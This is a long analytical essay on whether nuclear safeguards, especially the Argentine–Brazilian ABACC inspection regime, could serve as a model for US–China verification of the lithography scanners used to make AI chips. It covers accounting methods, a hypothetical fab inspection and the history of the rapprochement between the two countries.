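# Mutual safeguards between rivals: what ABACC and Euratom suggest for US–China verification of lithography machines

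## What are nuclear safeguards, and what would their equivalent for lithography machines be?

Nuclear safeguards are checks on whether a country uses its nuclear material and plants only in the ways it has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them worldwide, and counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Two regional systems operate alongside it. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, inspect each other's plants through a joint agency called ABACC. In the European Union, the European Commission inspects civil nuclear material under the Euratom treaty, both in nuclear-armed France and in states without nuclear weapons.

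Similar safeguards might one day apply to computer chips. Governments could limit artificial intelligence by limiting the computing power it runs on, which comes from chips that factories print with machines called lithography scanners. The United States and China have no agreement to do this today, but if they made one, each would want to know what the other was doing with its scanners. Nuclear safeguards are an obvious place to look for a model, because they let outsiders check an industry with both civil and military uses while it keeps operating.

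### The unequal bargain

Most safeguards rest on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which sets different obligations for nuclear-weapon states and other members. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States qualify. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, the treaty confirms its right to civil nuclear energy, and all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five also promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others build them, but the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors.

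All five have since volunteered some of their civil plants. According to ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a note by Britain's nuclear regulator, they did so because other states feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Hiroshima for Global Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, describes the offers as a response to the complaint that the treaty discriminates. The offers commit a state to little. According to a later review by the same project, in 2022 the IAEA had one power reactor and one enrichment plant under safeguards in China, and a single storage facility in the United States. A weapon state may also withdraw material from safeguards, on terms set in its agreement.

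Two powers of similar standing seem unlikely to copy the NPT's arrangement for chips. A lithography treaty modeled on the NPT would exempt countries that were already making the most advanced chips by a chosen date and inspect the rest. China would probably be among the inspected, opening its factories to a rival that opened none. The exempt side's promise would also be worth very little, since nobody could check it. Voluntary offers would not fix this, because a government with something to hide would offer a different building for inspection. The NPT exempts both the US and China, so neither is used to full inspection, and equal duties over scanners would require something of both that the NPT never has.

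### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards are unequal in who must accept them, but the method itself is neutral. It starts with a declaration. A state under full safeguards reports its nuclear material to the IAEA and submits the design of any new plant as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then compare the building with the design. They may visit before the builders pour the concrete, and later they walk through with the plans, looking for anything not in the drawings that would allow undeclared production. According to the IAEA's guidance for designers of enrichment plants, the agency also lists each plant's essential equipment. It treats the plant as able to operate until that equipment is removed or disabled.

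Next comes accounting. The IAEA, in a 2024 guide to its safeguards, compares this to a bank audit: the inspector checks the plant's books against the state's reports, and then checks that the material is really there. For each accounting area the basic sum is

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

When a plant handles uranium as loose powder or gas, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts is almost never exactly zero, because every scale and sampling method has some error. Inspectors must judge whether these errors could explain the gap. They rarely measure everything, and instead pick items at random. They use different instruments to detect different kinds of cheating, from replacing a full container with an empty one to repeatedly removing tiny amounts.

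Seals and cameras keep inspectors' findings valid between visits. If a seal is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the container's contents again. In 2023 the agency had 26,000 seals in place and maintained 1,376 cameras. Inspectors may visit by appointment, at short notice or unannounced, and may wipe surfaces to collect dust that could carry traces of undeclared work.

In the last step, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state every year, and the wording depends on how much its inspectors were entitled to see. In 1991, the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, part of it hidden inside the declared nuclear programme, showed that safeguards had worked well on declared material and poorly on anything else. In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Where the protocol is in force and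 inspectors have found nothing suspicious, the agency concludes that *all* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For a state with full safeguards but no protocol, it draws that conclusion only about *declared* material. The protocol also requires states to report the manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear equipment, and it lets inspectors visit the places where the equipment is made. These rules may be the most useful precedent for lithography because they cover machines.

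Enrichment plants are especially sensitive because the same type of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or weapons material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, raises that share to a few per cent for reactor fuel, or to the far higher levels that weapons need. By the time uranium is fit for a reactor, most of the separation work needed to reach weapons levels is done, so inspectors have little time to catch an operator who cheats. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives detection goals of one year for 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in natural or low-enriched uranium, and one month for 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium, which is 20 per cent uranium-235 or more. An operator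 might cheat by diverting part of the declared flow, feeding in undeclared uranium to make extra fuel, or enriching beyond the declared maximum.

### What a scanner does

A chip factory, or fab, depends on a comparable machine, the lithography scanner. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) compares lithography to developing a photograph. The scanner shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, leaving the pattern on the wafer. The fab repeats this dozens of times to build the circuit layer by layer.

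Finer patterns require light with a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older generation, use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or longer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres and need a different design because air and glass absorb EUV light. They work in a vacuum and steer the beam with nearly flawless mirrors. They make the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin every second. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the EUV scanners on the market, and the Dutch government bars their sale to China.

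DUV machines can print finer patterns than their light would allow in a single exposure if the fab splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, each in the gaps left by the last. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) describe how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used this method to make chips of the "seven-nanometre" generation (a trade name more than a measurement). They consider the method inefficient, hard to scale up and prone to defects, and they see no current alternative to ASML's EUV machines at five nanometres and below, the generations behind the best AI chips. Even so, an agreement that counted only EUV scanners would not cover the DUV machines used for this method.

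### Why scanners might serve as a control point

Large AI systems need computing power, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and unlike data or algorithms it takes a physical form that outsiders can detect, count and withhold. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, and production of the lithography scanners used to make them is even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that such a narrow supply chain makes it feasible to monitor production. They think covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today. If dangerous systems come to need only weaker or fewer chips, secret fabs would become more plausible, and tracking chipmaking equipment would help to expose them.

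An EUV scanner is also hard to hide. It weighs about 180 tonnes and, according to VerWey, travels in 40 containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Once installed, it needs a steady supply of spare parts and software, and regular visits from ASML's engineers. One machine costs around $180 million, about as much as the IAEA's regular safeguards budget for 2023 (€162 million).

Scanner safeguards would govern only future chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in the world, and inspecting a fab would not find any of those in a hidden data centre. Scanner safeguards could therefore be only one part of a limit on AI computing.

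Existing proposals would monitor chips and fabs, but not the lithography machines themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor chips from fabrication onwards and halt production wherever monitoring was not feasible. It would also allow limits on yearly output to stop any party from preparing a breakout, in which it would leave or break the agreement and quickly build up what the agreement limited. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests fab inspections to check that a plant makes only authorised designs or no more than a set number of chips, but it treats EUV machines as equipment to restrict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written with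 the United States and China in mind, describes fab monitoring as one way to locate new chips before tracking them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include fab inspections, two include production caps, and none includes both.

### What an agreement could cover

No published proposal appears to put the scanner itself under safeguards, so the scheme below is extrapolated from nuclear practice. An agreement could cover any or all of four things.

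| Object | What each side would declare | What an inspector could check | Nearest nuclear practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Every scanner, by model and serial number | A count on the factory floor, set against the makers' delivery records | Item counting; equipment reports under the Additional Protocol |
| Location | The fab and bay where each scanner stands | Seals, cameras and unannounced visits | Seals and cameras between inspections |
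| Configuration | EUV or DUV, and any upgrades | The machine against its declared specification | Design verification |
| Output | Wafers exposed each month, and the broad class of chip | Machine counters, wafer counts, sample chips | Material accounting |

The number and location of machines look easiest to verify, and that information would be useful even on its own. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody had published any evidence when Gilli and colleagues wrote in July. With a shared register, inspectors could visit every listed site and check whether each scanner was where it should be, instead of searching China for a missing machine.

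Configuration and output are harder to verify because nuclear accounting tracks the material that makes a bomb, while a scanner is only a capacity to make chips. Counting EUV machines reveals a fair amount about what a country can make, because fabs buy them for the finest patterns. Counting DUV machines reveals much less, since the same model may print chips for cars on one shift and layers of an AI chip on the next.

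### One imaginary fab

In a hypothetical example, a fab in either country declares ten DUV scanners, no EUV scanners and a single product, chips for cars. It reports processing 40,000 wafers a month, each of which goes through a scanner 30 times, for a total of 1.2 million passes a month.

On the first visit, the inspector walks the floor with the plans and checks the serial numbers of the ten scanners against the register. She also looks for anything the plans leave out, such as an empty bay with the power and foundations for an eleventh scanner. She fits a sealed counter to each scanner and installs cameras at the doors that are wide enough to move a scanner through.

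Some months later she returns unannounced, and the counters show 1.5 million passes for the past month. The fab's engineers attribute 50,000 of the extra passes to test wafers and repeated work, and their records support this. The other 250,000 are unexplained. If an AI chip made by repeated DUV exposure needs 50 passes per wafer, they could have produced 5,000 wafers, or 150,000 AI chips a month at 30 working chips per wafer. They could equally have come from about 8,300 extra wafers of car chips that a manager failed to report.

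The counters cannot distinguish between these two explanations. An inspector would have to examine the wafers, masks or production records, which a chipmaker least wants a rival's inspector to see. The agreement would also need its own version of the nuclear detection goals, specifying how much unexplained output matters and how soon it must be detected.

If the missing wafers turn out to be car chips, the inspector can report that the ten declared scanners did permitted work. This resembles the IAEA's narrower conclusion about declared material. To check whether an undeclared eleventh scanner is running in another city, each government would use the makers' delivery records and its own intelligence.

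## How did Argentina and Brazil move from rivalry to mutual inspection?

Argentina and Brazil took twelve years to let each other's inspectors into their nuclear plants. They settled a dispute over a river in 1979 and created ABACC in 1991. In between, each government announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at a plant outside any international safeguards, but the talks continued.

Many of the details come from a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where historians gave declassified documents to retired diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries and questioned them for three days. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript as *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. They caution that such witnesses tend to remember the process as smoother than it was, partly because both countries still use the success story to resist stricter international controls.

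### A quarrel over a dam

Both countries refused to join the NPT, which they thought would keep them technologically dependent while the great powers kept their arsenals. Each country's armed forces also had plans for war with the other. But their worst dispute of the 1970s was over Itaipu, a huge hydroelectric dam that Brazil was building on the Paraná river a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina feared that Itaipu would rule out its own planned dam downstream and disrupt the water level at its river ports. Some Argentines called it a "water bomb" that Brazil could release onto the plains below. Brazil expected the dam to supply about 30 per cent of its energy, and one of its diplomats recalled that Brazil saw Argentina's objections as almost a cause for war.

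The dispute over the Itaipu dam also blocked nuclear talks. Between 1967 and 1979, Brazilian officials tried three times to reach a nuclear agreement and Argentine officials tried once, but all four attempts failed. In 1974 Brazil's president ruled out any progress until the two countries had resolved the dispute. When Brazil raised nuclear cooperation again in August 1979, Argentina gave the same answer.

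In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed a settlement in which Argentina accepted the dam and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the treaty governing the use of the river. Both had to give up positions they had defended for years. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, told the Rio meeting that his country had insisted on accounting for a flood expected once in ten thousand years. The agreement also led engineers to share more than the treaty required, and Brazil took Argentine advice on how fast to fill the reservoir.

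Seven months later, in May 1980, General João Figueiredo made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian head of state since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla, his Argentine counterpart, signed the two countries' first nuclear cooperation agreement. The agreement required little of either country. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) points out that neither side gave up a possible path to nuclear weapons, and both military governments were speeding up their programmes at the time. But the agreement led to informal meetings between technical experts, which became important later.

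### Enrichment in secret

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a secret plant in Patagonia. Argentine officials said they had built it because the United States, under President Carter, had stopped supplying low-enriched uranium for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. The Argentine president warned Brazil in a personal letter before the announcement. The letter leaked, and the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a bomb.

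Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then a young diplomat on Brazil's National Security Council, remembered surprise in the capital. A colleague at the embassy in Buenos Aires looked into the Pilcaniyeu plant's electricity supply and concluded, without going inside, that it was too small to run the compressors for large-scale enrichment. Brazil's nuclear establishment redoubled its efforts to enrich uranium, but Mallea and colleagues found no sign that officials saw the plant as a military threat.

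In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, proposed mutual inspection to both governments. According to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, he presented it as a personal initiative that might calm fears of an arms race. Brazil dismissed the idea at once, but Argentina kept coming back to it. In May 1984 a Brazilian diplomat unofficially suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina's new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, was in favour, but other parts of the Brazilian government were not, and the foreign ministry had to withdraw the suggestion. In 1985 Argentina went further and proposed mutual inspection itself.

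In September 1985 Brazil's army minister spoke publicly in favour of building nuclear weapons. In October Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu. In November President Alfonsín travelled to the border town of Foz do Iguaçu to meet José Sarney, Brazil's first civilian president in two decades. Adolfo Saracho, who headed nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said Alfonsín knew about both the speech and the flights when he made the trip.

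Argentina wanted its joint declaration with Brazil to mention "bilateral safeguards". The Brazilian Ministry of Foreign Relations' *Information for the Meeting on Nuclear Issues with Argentine Authorities* (1985), a brief dated 8 November, suggested rejecting any proposal for mutual inspection. Some Brazilian diplomats suspected that Argentina mainly wanted to make its own enrichment programme look respectable. Brazil offered a joint working group instead. The presidents declared that their programmes were peaceful, and Alfonsín toured the Itaipu dam. Each side later credited its own president with the idea for the tour. Brazil had conceded nothing that an outsider could check, but the two countries now had a standing group for further talks.

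### The presidents' visits

In August 1986 *Folha* reported deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, a Brazilian air force site in the Amazon, apparently drilled for a nuclear test. Brazil told Argentina in an unsigned note that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Ornstein doubted this because the site looked unsuitable for waste. Castro Neves, who had been there, said groundwater made it unsuitable for either waste or explosions. Argentina did not press the matter.

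Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. A Wilson Center dossier presents the invitation as an attempt to increase openness after Cachimbo. Saracho, who helped to organise the visit, called it a unilateral gesture, though he admitted that officials had wondered whether Brazil would return it. Castro Neves recalled that Brazilian officials' first reaction was that they would now have to open Aramar, their own enrichment site in São Paulo state.

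Sarney arrived in July 1987 with a party of about a hundred, and Argentine technicians answered their questions. Defesa Aérea & Naval's *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente* reprints an interview in which Sarney said the visit had shown that Argentina was ten years ahead of Brazil. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission, Rex Nazareth, opposed a return invitation because he expected each opening to bring demands for another. Castro Neves thought Nazareth was mostly protecting his own position. But the navy, which ran Aramar, agreed to open it.

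In September 1987, before announcing that Brazil could also enrich uranium, Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to Buenos Aires with a personal letter. A secret cable from the Brazilian Embassy in Buenos Aires (1987) contains Alfonsín's reply, addressed to "My dear President and friend". Ricupero compared the enrichment news to an equaliser in a football match, saying that Brazilians who had refused to negotiate while Brazil was behind could now accept a freeze.

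Alfonsín visited Aramar in April 1988, and the two presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee. In November Sarney went to Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, where Argentina had been building a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The presidents had now visited three of South America's most sensitive nuclear sites in sixteen months.

On these tours, visitors saw enough to judge a plant's size and capacity, but their hosts kept manufacturing details to themselves. The tours were not inspections, since nobody measured uranium or attached seals. Ornstein, who went on all of them, said the presidents and some of their staff could not easily follow the explanations. Each side still learned about the other's technology. Argentina enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, and its engineers rather envied Brazil's more modern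 centrifuges. The visits also made it harder for either president to go back to secrecy.

### Two sets of books

Technicians had started earlier, with less publicity. Argentine scientists visited a nuclear research institute in São Paulo in December 1986, seven months before Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu. Until the mid-1980s, each country had kept its own accounts of nuclear material. But both knew the IAEA's methods, because they had accepted its safeguards at individual plants while refusing them for their whole programmes.

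Saracho recalled that the joint working group met about every four months. Its technical groups compared the two countries' accounting systems and worked out common rules. ABACC's directors told Dunlap in 2014 that the experts met monthly, alternating between the countries, to design "a sort of mini-IAEA".

The two countries' accounting systems had to match so that inspectors could tell whether uranium was missing. Suppose an Argentine inspector audits a Brazilian fuel plant and finds less uranium than the books record. She needs to know where the accounting area begins and ends, when a delivery counts as received, and how much measurement error the operator may claim. If the two countries answer these questions differently, the gap may come from the difference in rules rather than from missing uranium. Without shared rules, a joint agency would have spent its first years arguing about these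 questions.

The directors said that politicians could decide to create ABACC only after the technical groups had done this work. They had a reason to stress the role of people like themselves, but the dates support them. Brazil refused even the words "bilateral safeguards" in 1985, then let its experts spend five years working out how such safeguards might operate. The work was probably acceptable because it committed nobody to an inspection. It also continued after the change of presidents, because many officials stayed in their jobs.

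Money was short, and when the commissions could not pay for international travel, technicians met in the towns on either side of the border and crossed the bridge between them. The two countries' 1988 plan to develop an advanced reactor together was gradually dropped for lack of funds and political interest. Shared accounting was much cheaper, and the United States sometimes paid for joint training in it.

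### From common rules to an agency

Argentina and Brazil elected new presidents in 1989, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor. Nuclear cooperation sped up under them, though some foreign observers had expected it to suffer. Collor held a public ceremony in September 1990 to close one of the Cachimbo shafts. On 28 November he and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu and announced a common system of accounting and control for all nuclear activities in both countries. They also agreed to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

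The two governments reached the binding agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991, and created ABACC to apply the common system. Their main concession was to ban "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasts to dig canals. Both had defended their right to these since the 1960s, although the devices would have been hard to tell from bombs. Ornstein described the ban as an indefinite moratorium and said that neither country had changed its mind about the principle. The agreement opened the way for Argentina to join the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after three decades of refusing.

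### Why did they do it?

Scholars have explained the change in several ways, and the dates help to test these explanations. A complete explanation has to cover two stages, because the change began under military governments, which settled the dam dispute and signed a nuclear agreement, and ended under elected presidents, who accepted inspection.

Argentina and Brazil began moving away from rivalry before civilian rule returned. Argentina's interest in mutual inspection also dates from military rule, when its generals took up Findley's idea. Democracy probably did help the two countries reach an agreement. Ornstein thought that elected leaders had the legitimacy to make historic commitments, which military rulers sometimes avoided. Alfonsín could move quickly because defeat in the 1982 Falklands war had discredited Argentina's armed forces. But Sarney, who had become president only because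 president-elect Tancredo Neves had died, still needed the support of Brazil's armed forces.

Personal trust between Alfonsín and Sarney doesn't explain the inspections, though the visits are hard to imagine without it. The two spoke different languages and rarely wrote to each other, but several witnesses described real sympathy between them. Yet Sarney never agreed to inspections. Menem and Collor did, and Ornstein saw nothing between those two beyond "pure and cold protocol".

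Nuclear experts from the two countries were in touch throughout. The heads of the two nuclear commissions knew each other from the IAEA's board, and *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* describes technical cooperation growing while the dam dispute still looked intractable. But the four failed attempts at an agreement suggest that experts could not get far until their governments wanted a deal. The experts' contacts help to explain why ABACC worked more than why politicians chose it.

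Resentment of the NPT helps explain why Argentina and Brazil inspected each other, but it can't alone explain the timing, because both had resented the treaty since the 1960s. Ornstein said openly that Argentina wanted to reassure the world without accepting IAEA safeguards on its whole programme, and he saw an agreement with Brazil as the only way to do so. The plan only partly worked, since both countries ended up accepting IAEA safeguards as well.

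Economic motives fit the end of the rapprochement better than its start, when trade between the two countries was modest. By 1989 both had severe inflation, and both new presidents had promised to fix the economy. Finance ministries complained that nuclear programmes used up money and put off foreign investors. The treaty founding Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, came in March 1991, four months before the one founding ABACC. Because the two projects developed at the same time, it is hard to say that either caused the other.

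A US law of 1978 cut off nuclear exports to countries that refused full safeguards. Argentina and Brazil responded by stepping up their own enrichment work, partly in secret, but the pressure also gave them a common grievance. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, sees the military governments' cooperation as partly a response to Carter's policy. Washington later came to support mutual inspection. In January 1984 a US diplomat told an Argentine colleague that relations "would improve substantially" if the two countries adopted it and renounced nuclear explosives. The eventual rewards were modest. Argentina revived nuclear cooperation with the United States, France and Canada, but not in sensitive technology, and Castro Neves said that Brazil found such technology no easier to buy.

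The causes changed over time. The generals seem to have settled in 1979 largely because they were weak. Argentina had come close to war with Chile the year before, and Brazil's rulers faced rising debt and growing unrest. Over the next decade, Argentina kept asking for mutual inspection and experts from the two countries kept meeting, so the elected presidents had a plan ready to adopt. In 1990, economic trouble and the wish for better relations with Washington pushed them to adopt it.

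### Were they ever enemies?

How much this history proves depends on how afraid the two countries were of each other. One group of scholars believes that by the late 1970s each government had real fears about the other's nuclear plans and an arms race was possible. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), a summary of the Rio meeting, rejects this view and describes a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. Dunlap likewise calls the countries "rivals rather than mortal enemies". Doyle, in *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*, reports on a 1998 workshop whose participants said security concerns between the two had never been "overriding".

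Spektor found that supporters of a Brazilian bomb were never dominant, and that the navy, which won control of most of the programme, argued against one. Shortly before Brazil's military government ended in March 1985, the air force minister did propose a nuclear test for the government's last full day in power, using uranium bought from China. But Castro Neves, who had to assess the paper proposing it, said that by the paper's own account Brazil lacked the means, and that President Figueiredo dismissed the idea as madness.

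It is harder to judge how much the Cachimbo shafts alarmed Argentina. At a workshop in 1996, participants from both countries did not dispute the claim that the news had seriously worried officials and scientists. In 2012 Ornstein remembered only "some bewilderment". The earlier account was closer to the events, and the later witnesses had a success story to protect. Argentina's actions at the time are better evidence than either account. It accepted a doubtful explanation and invited Brazil's president to its most sensitive plant, which a government that feared a Brazilian bomb would probably not have done.

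The rivalry was therefore real, but the nuclear fear in it was fairly mild. Mallea and colleagues broadly agree with the political scientist Jacques Hymans that the nuclear arrangements were more a result of growing trust than its cause. The case shows that rivals can open secret plants to each other years before they agree to inspections, but not that inspections can make enemies trust each other. The editors leave open whether the lessons hold where there is real enmity.

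Argentina and Brazil also had little to lose, because they had no nuclear weapons to give up and no industrial-scale enrichment to limit. By 1987 they were roughly level in nuclear technology. When the historians at Rio asked what would have happened if both countries had been able to make large amounts of weapons-grade uranium by the end of the 1970s, two of the Brazilian diplomats said the question was very hard to answer. It would be even harder to answer for the United States and China, which already have nuclear weapons and are far from level in lithography.

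## How does ABACC inspect an enrichment plant?

ABACC has 23 permanent staff and no laboratory of its own, yet it checks the nuclear material in 75 facilities, five of which enrich uranium. It relies mostly on engineers and technicians from the two countries' nuclear industries, who leave their jobs for a few days at a time to inspect plants across the border.

These inspectors apply the Common System even at Aramar, the Brazilian navy's enrichment site. The system's shared rules grew out of the experts' meetings of the 1980s.

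### A small agency with borrowed inspectors

Argentina and Brazil have equal numbers at every level of ABACC, so neither can outvote the other. A Commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians sets ABACC's guidelines and supervises its work. The Secretariat below it has six members from each country. Its two most senior members, the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, swap posts every year, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*. Dunlap found that most of the jobs below them are also paired, with an Argentine and a Brazilian sharing responsibility for planning, operations, accounting and technical support.

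The two governments also split ABACC's annual budget equally. In 2022 it was about $5 million, less than 3 per cent of the price of one EUV scanner. The true cost is probably higher, because both countries also provide inspectors, laboratory work and equipment maintenance.

In 2024 ABACC had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors on its list and used 55 of them. Each government nominates its own candidates, and the Commission appoints them. Argentines inspect only in Brazil and Brazilians only in Argentina. ABACC's directors told Dunlap that this means the inspectors know the technology of any plant they visit, whereas an IAEA inspector may not know it in detail. Their expertise also creates a risk for the host, because industry in the inspector's own country might want to copy what she saw.

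ABACC also depends on the governments it checks. It has to ask each country's nuclear authority for inspectors and laboratory services, and the same authority oversees the plants that ABACC inspects. *Regional Safeguards Arrangements*, a paper by Marzo, Lee Gonzales and other officials of ABACC and the two authorities, acknowledged that this double role was new in safeguards and still needed adjusting. Cross-inspection probably reduces this problem, because it gives each government a reason to lend good inspectors. If Argentina lent ABACC its weakest ones, it would mainly damage its own knowledge of Brazil.

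### From the plans to the cascade hall

Uranium reaches a centrifuge plant as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated. The operator warms a steel cylinder of it, and the gas flows into a cascade, a set of centrifuges joined by pipes. Each centrifuge separates the gas slightly. Two streams leave the cascade, one richer in uranium-235 (the product) and one poorer (the tails), and both turn solid again in fresh cylinders. This helps inspectors because all the declared uranium enters and leaves in cylinders they can weigh.

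ABACC's procedure follows the same order as the IAEA's, from declaration to conclusion. The limits given below for each check are inferences from how such plants work, not ABACC's findings.

Inspectors start by checking the cascades, pipes and cylinder connections against the declared design. Marzo and colleagues argue that ABACC's inspectors can re-check a plant's technical features at every inspection because they know the technology. A walk through the plant can reveal an extra cascade, or a new pipe that would let the operator send enriched gas through the machines again, but not a secret plant elsewhere or anything behind a cover.

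The inspectors then check the accounts. NTI, a US group that works on nuclear security, lists three kinds of report that ABACC receives on each accounting area: a regular list of changes in stock, a list of what was physically there at the last stocktaking, and a balance that connects the two. In 2024 ABACC processed 579 accounting reports and carried out 95 audits at the plants. An audit can find a cylinder that one plant recorded as shipped and another never recorded as received, but it will not catch an operator who falsifies the plant's records and reports in the same way.

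For that, inspectors have to measure the uranium themselves. In an enrichment plant two sums should balance, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235 in it:

feed = product + tails

feed × its U-235 share = (product × its U-235 share) + (tails × their U-235 share)

Suppose a plant declares that it fed in 100 tonnes of natural uranium over a year, at 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and made 11.1 tonnes of product at 4 per cent. If the tails are at 0.3 per cent, there should be 88.9 tonnes of them. The feed contained 711 kilograms of uranium-235, so inspectors should find 444 kilograms in the product and 267 in the tails.

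ABACC's inspectors weigh cylinders, take radiation measurements with portable instruments, and send small samples to a laboratory in Brazil or Argentina. ABACC developed a sampling method that traps uranium hexafluoride gas on alumina pellets, so that the sample travels as a solid. Its inspectors first used the method in a routine inspection of an enrichment plant in 2024.

If the operator has secretly removed 500 kilograms of product, the sums will be 500 kilograms short for uranium and 20 kilograms short for uranium-235. Weighing the product should reveal a gap that large. Removing a kilogram at a time is much harder to detect, because a 0.1% error in weighing the feed amounts to 100 kilograms of uranium.

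The sums must also include any gas still inside the machines. A centrifuge plant holds little of this gas, but a gaseous diffusion plant, such as Argentina's at Pilcaniyeu, holds far more. *Basic Aspects of a Safeguards Approach for a Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plant* (Marzo and Biaggio, 1997) lists measuring it among the difficulties of inspecting such plants. ABACC has therefore approved a separate inspection plan for each enrichment plant, which is practical because it has few to inspect.

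An operator could also cheat by attaching an undeclared cylinder of natural uranium, running the uranium through the cascade and removing the product. The accounts would still balance because they never included that uranium.

Seals and cameras help close this gap. A camera pointed at the places where cylinders attach should record an extra cylinder, and a seal on a valve shows whether anyone has opened the valve. In 2024 ABACC applied 1,265 seals across the two countries and owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras there. But a camera can't show what is inside a cylinder, and if the camera breaks, inspectors lose part of the record. ABACC and the IAEA have equipment that automatically reports its faults, but they have installed it only at four power reactors.

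Inspectors also collect dust. They took 56 of these environmental samples in 2024, which laboratories examine particle by particle. A particle of highly enriched uranium would cast doubt on a plant's claim to make only reactor fuel. But it would not show how much the plant had made, and it could have arrived on second-hand equipment.

An operator who knew the date of every visit could rearrange the pipes to enrich uranium further, then put them back before the inspectors arrived. Unannounced inspections make this riskier. According to Marzo and colleagues, ABACC inspected one small Brazilian centrifuge plant nine times a year in the mid-1990s: one full stocktaking, five interim inspections and three unannounced ones. These took about 30 inspector-days in total, compared with 21 at an Argentine fuel factory. Marzo and colleagues attributed the complexity of the work mainly to the need to verify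 that the enrichment plant was operating as declared.

Thirty inspector-days leave the plant without an inspector on at least eleven days out of twelve, so the deterrent depends on the operator not knowing which day the inspectors will come. ABACC may find the date hard to keep secret, because its inspectors have to take time off from their jobs and cross a border, and it recruits them through their governments. The IAEA offers some protection against leaks, because the two agencies make unannounced inspections both jointly and independently (Peixoto, 2010, *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*).

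After each mission, the inspectors write their report at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. The Secretariat evaluates it and sends its assessment to the authority of the country they inspected. If the information is inconsistent, ABACC can order a special inspection, which may include places or records that routine inspections do not cover. The IAEA works alongside ABACC, and the two share much of their equipment, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions.

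### A year of inspections

ABACC carried out all the inspections it had planned for 2024.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| of which enrichment facilities | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical stocktaking inspections | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| **All inspections** | **52** | **60** | **112** |
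| Visits to verify design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Effort in inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil has a third of the facilities but took up seven in ten inspector-days, partly because the Angra 2 power station moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September 2024 and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. ABACC puts the resulting rise in total effort at nearly 40 per cent in one part of its report and 60 per cent in another. Brazil also had 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections, probably because of its centrifuge plants more than the fuel transfer. Surprise matters most where an operator could change the layout and then change it back.

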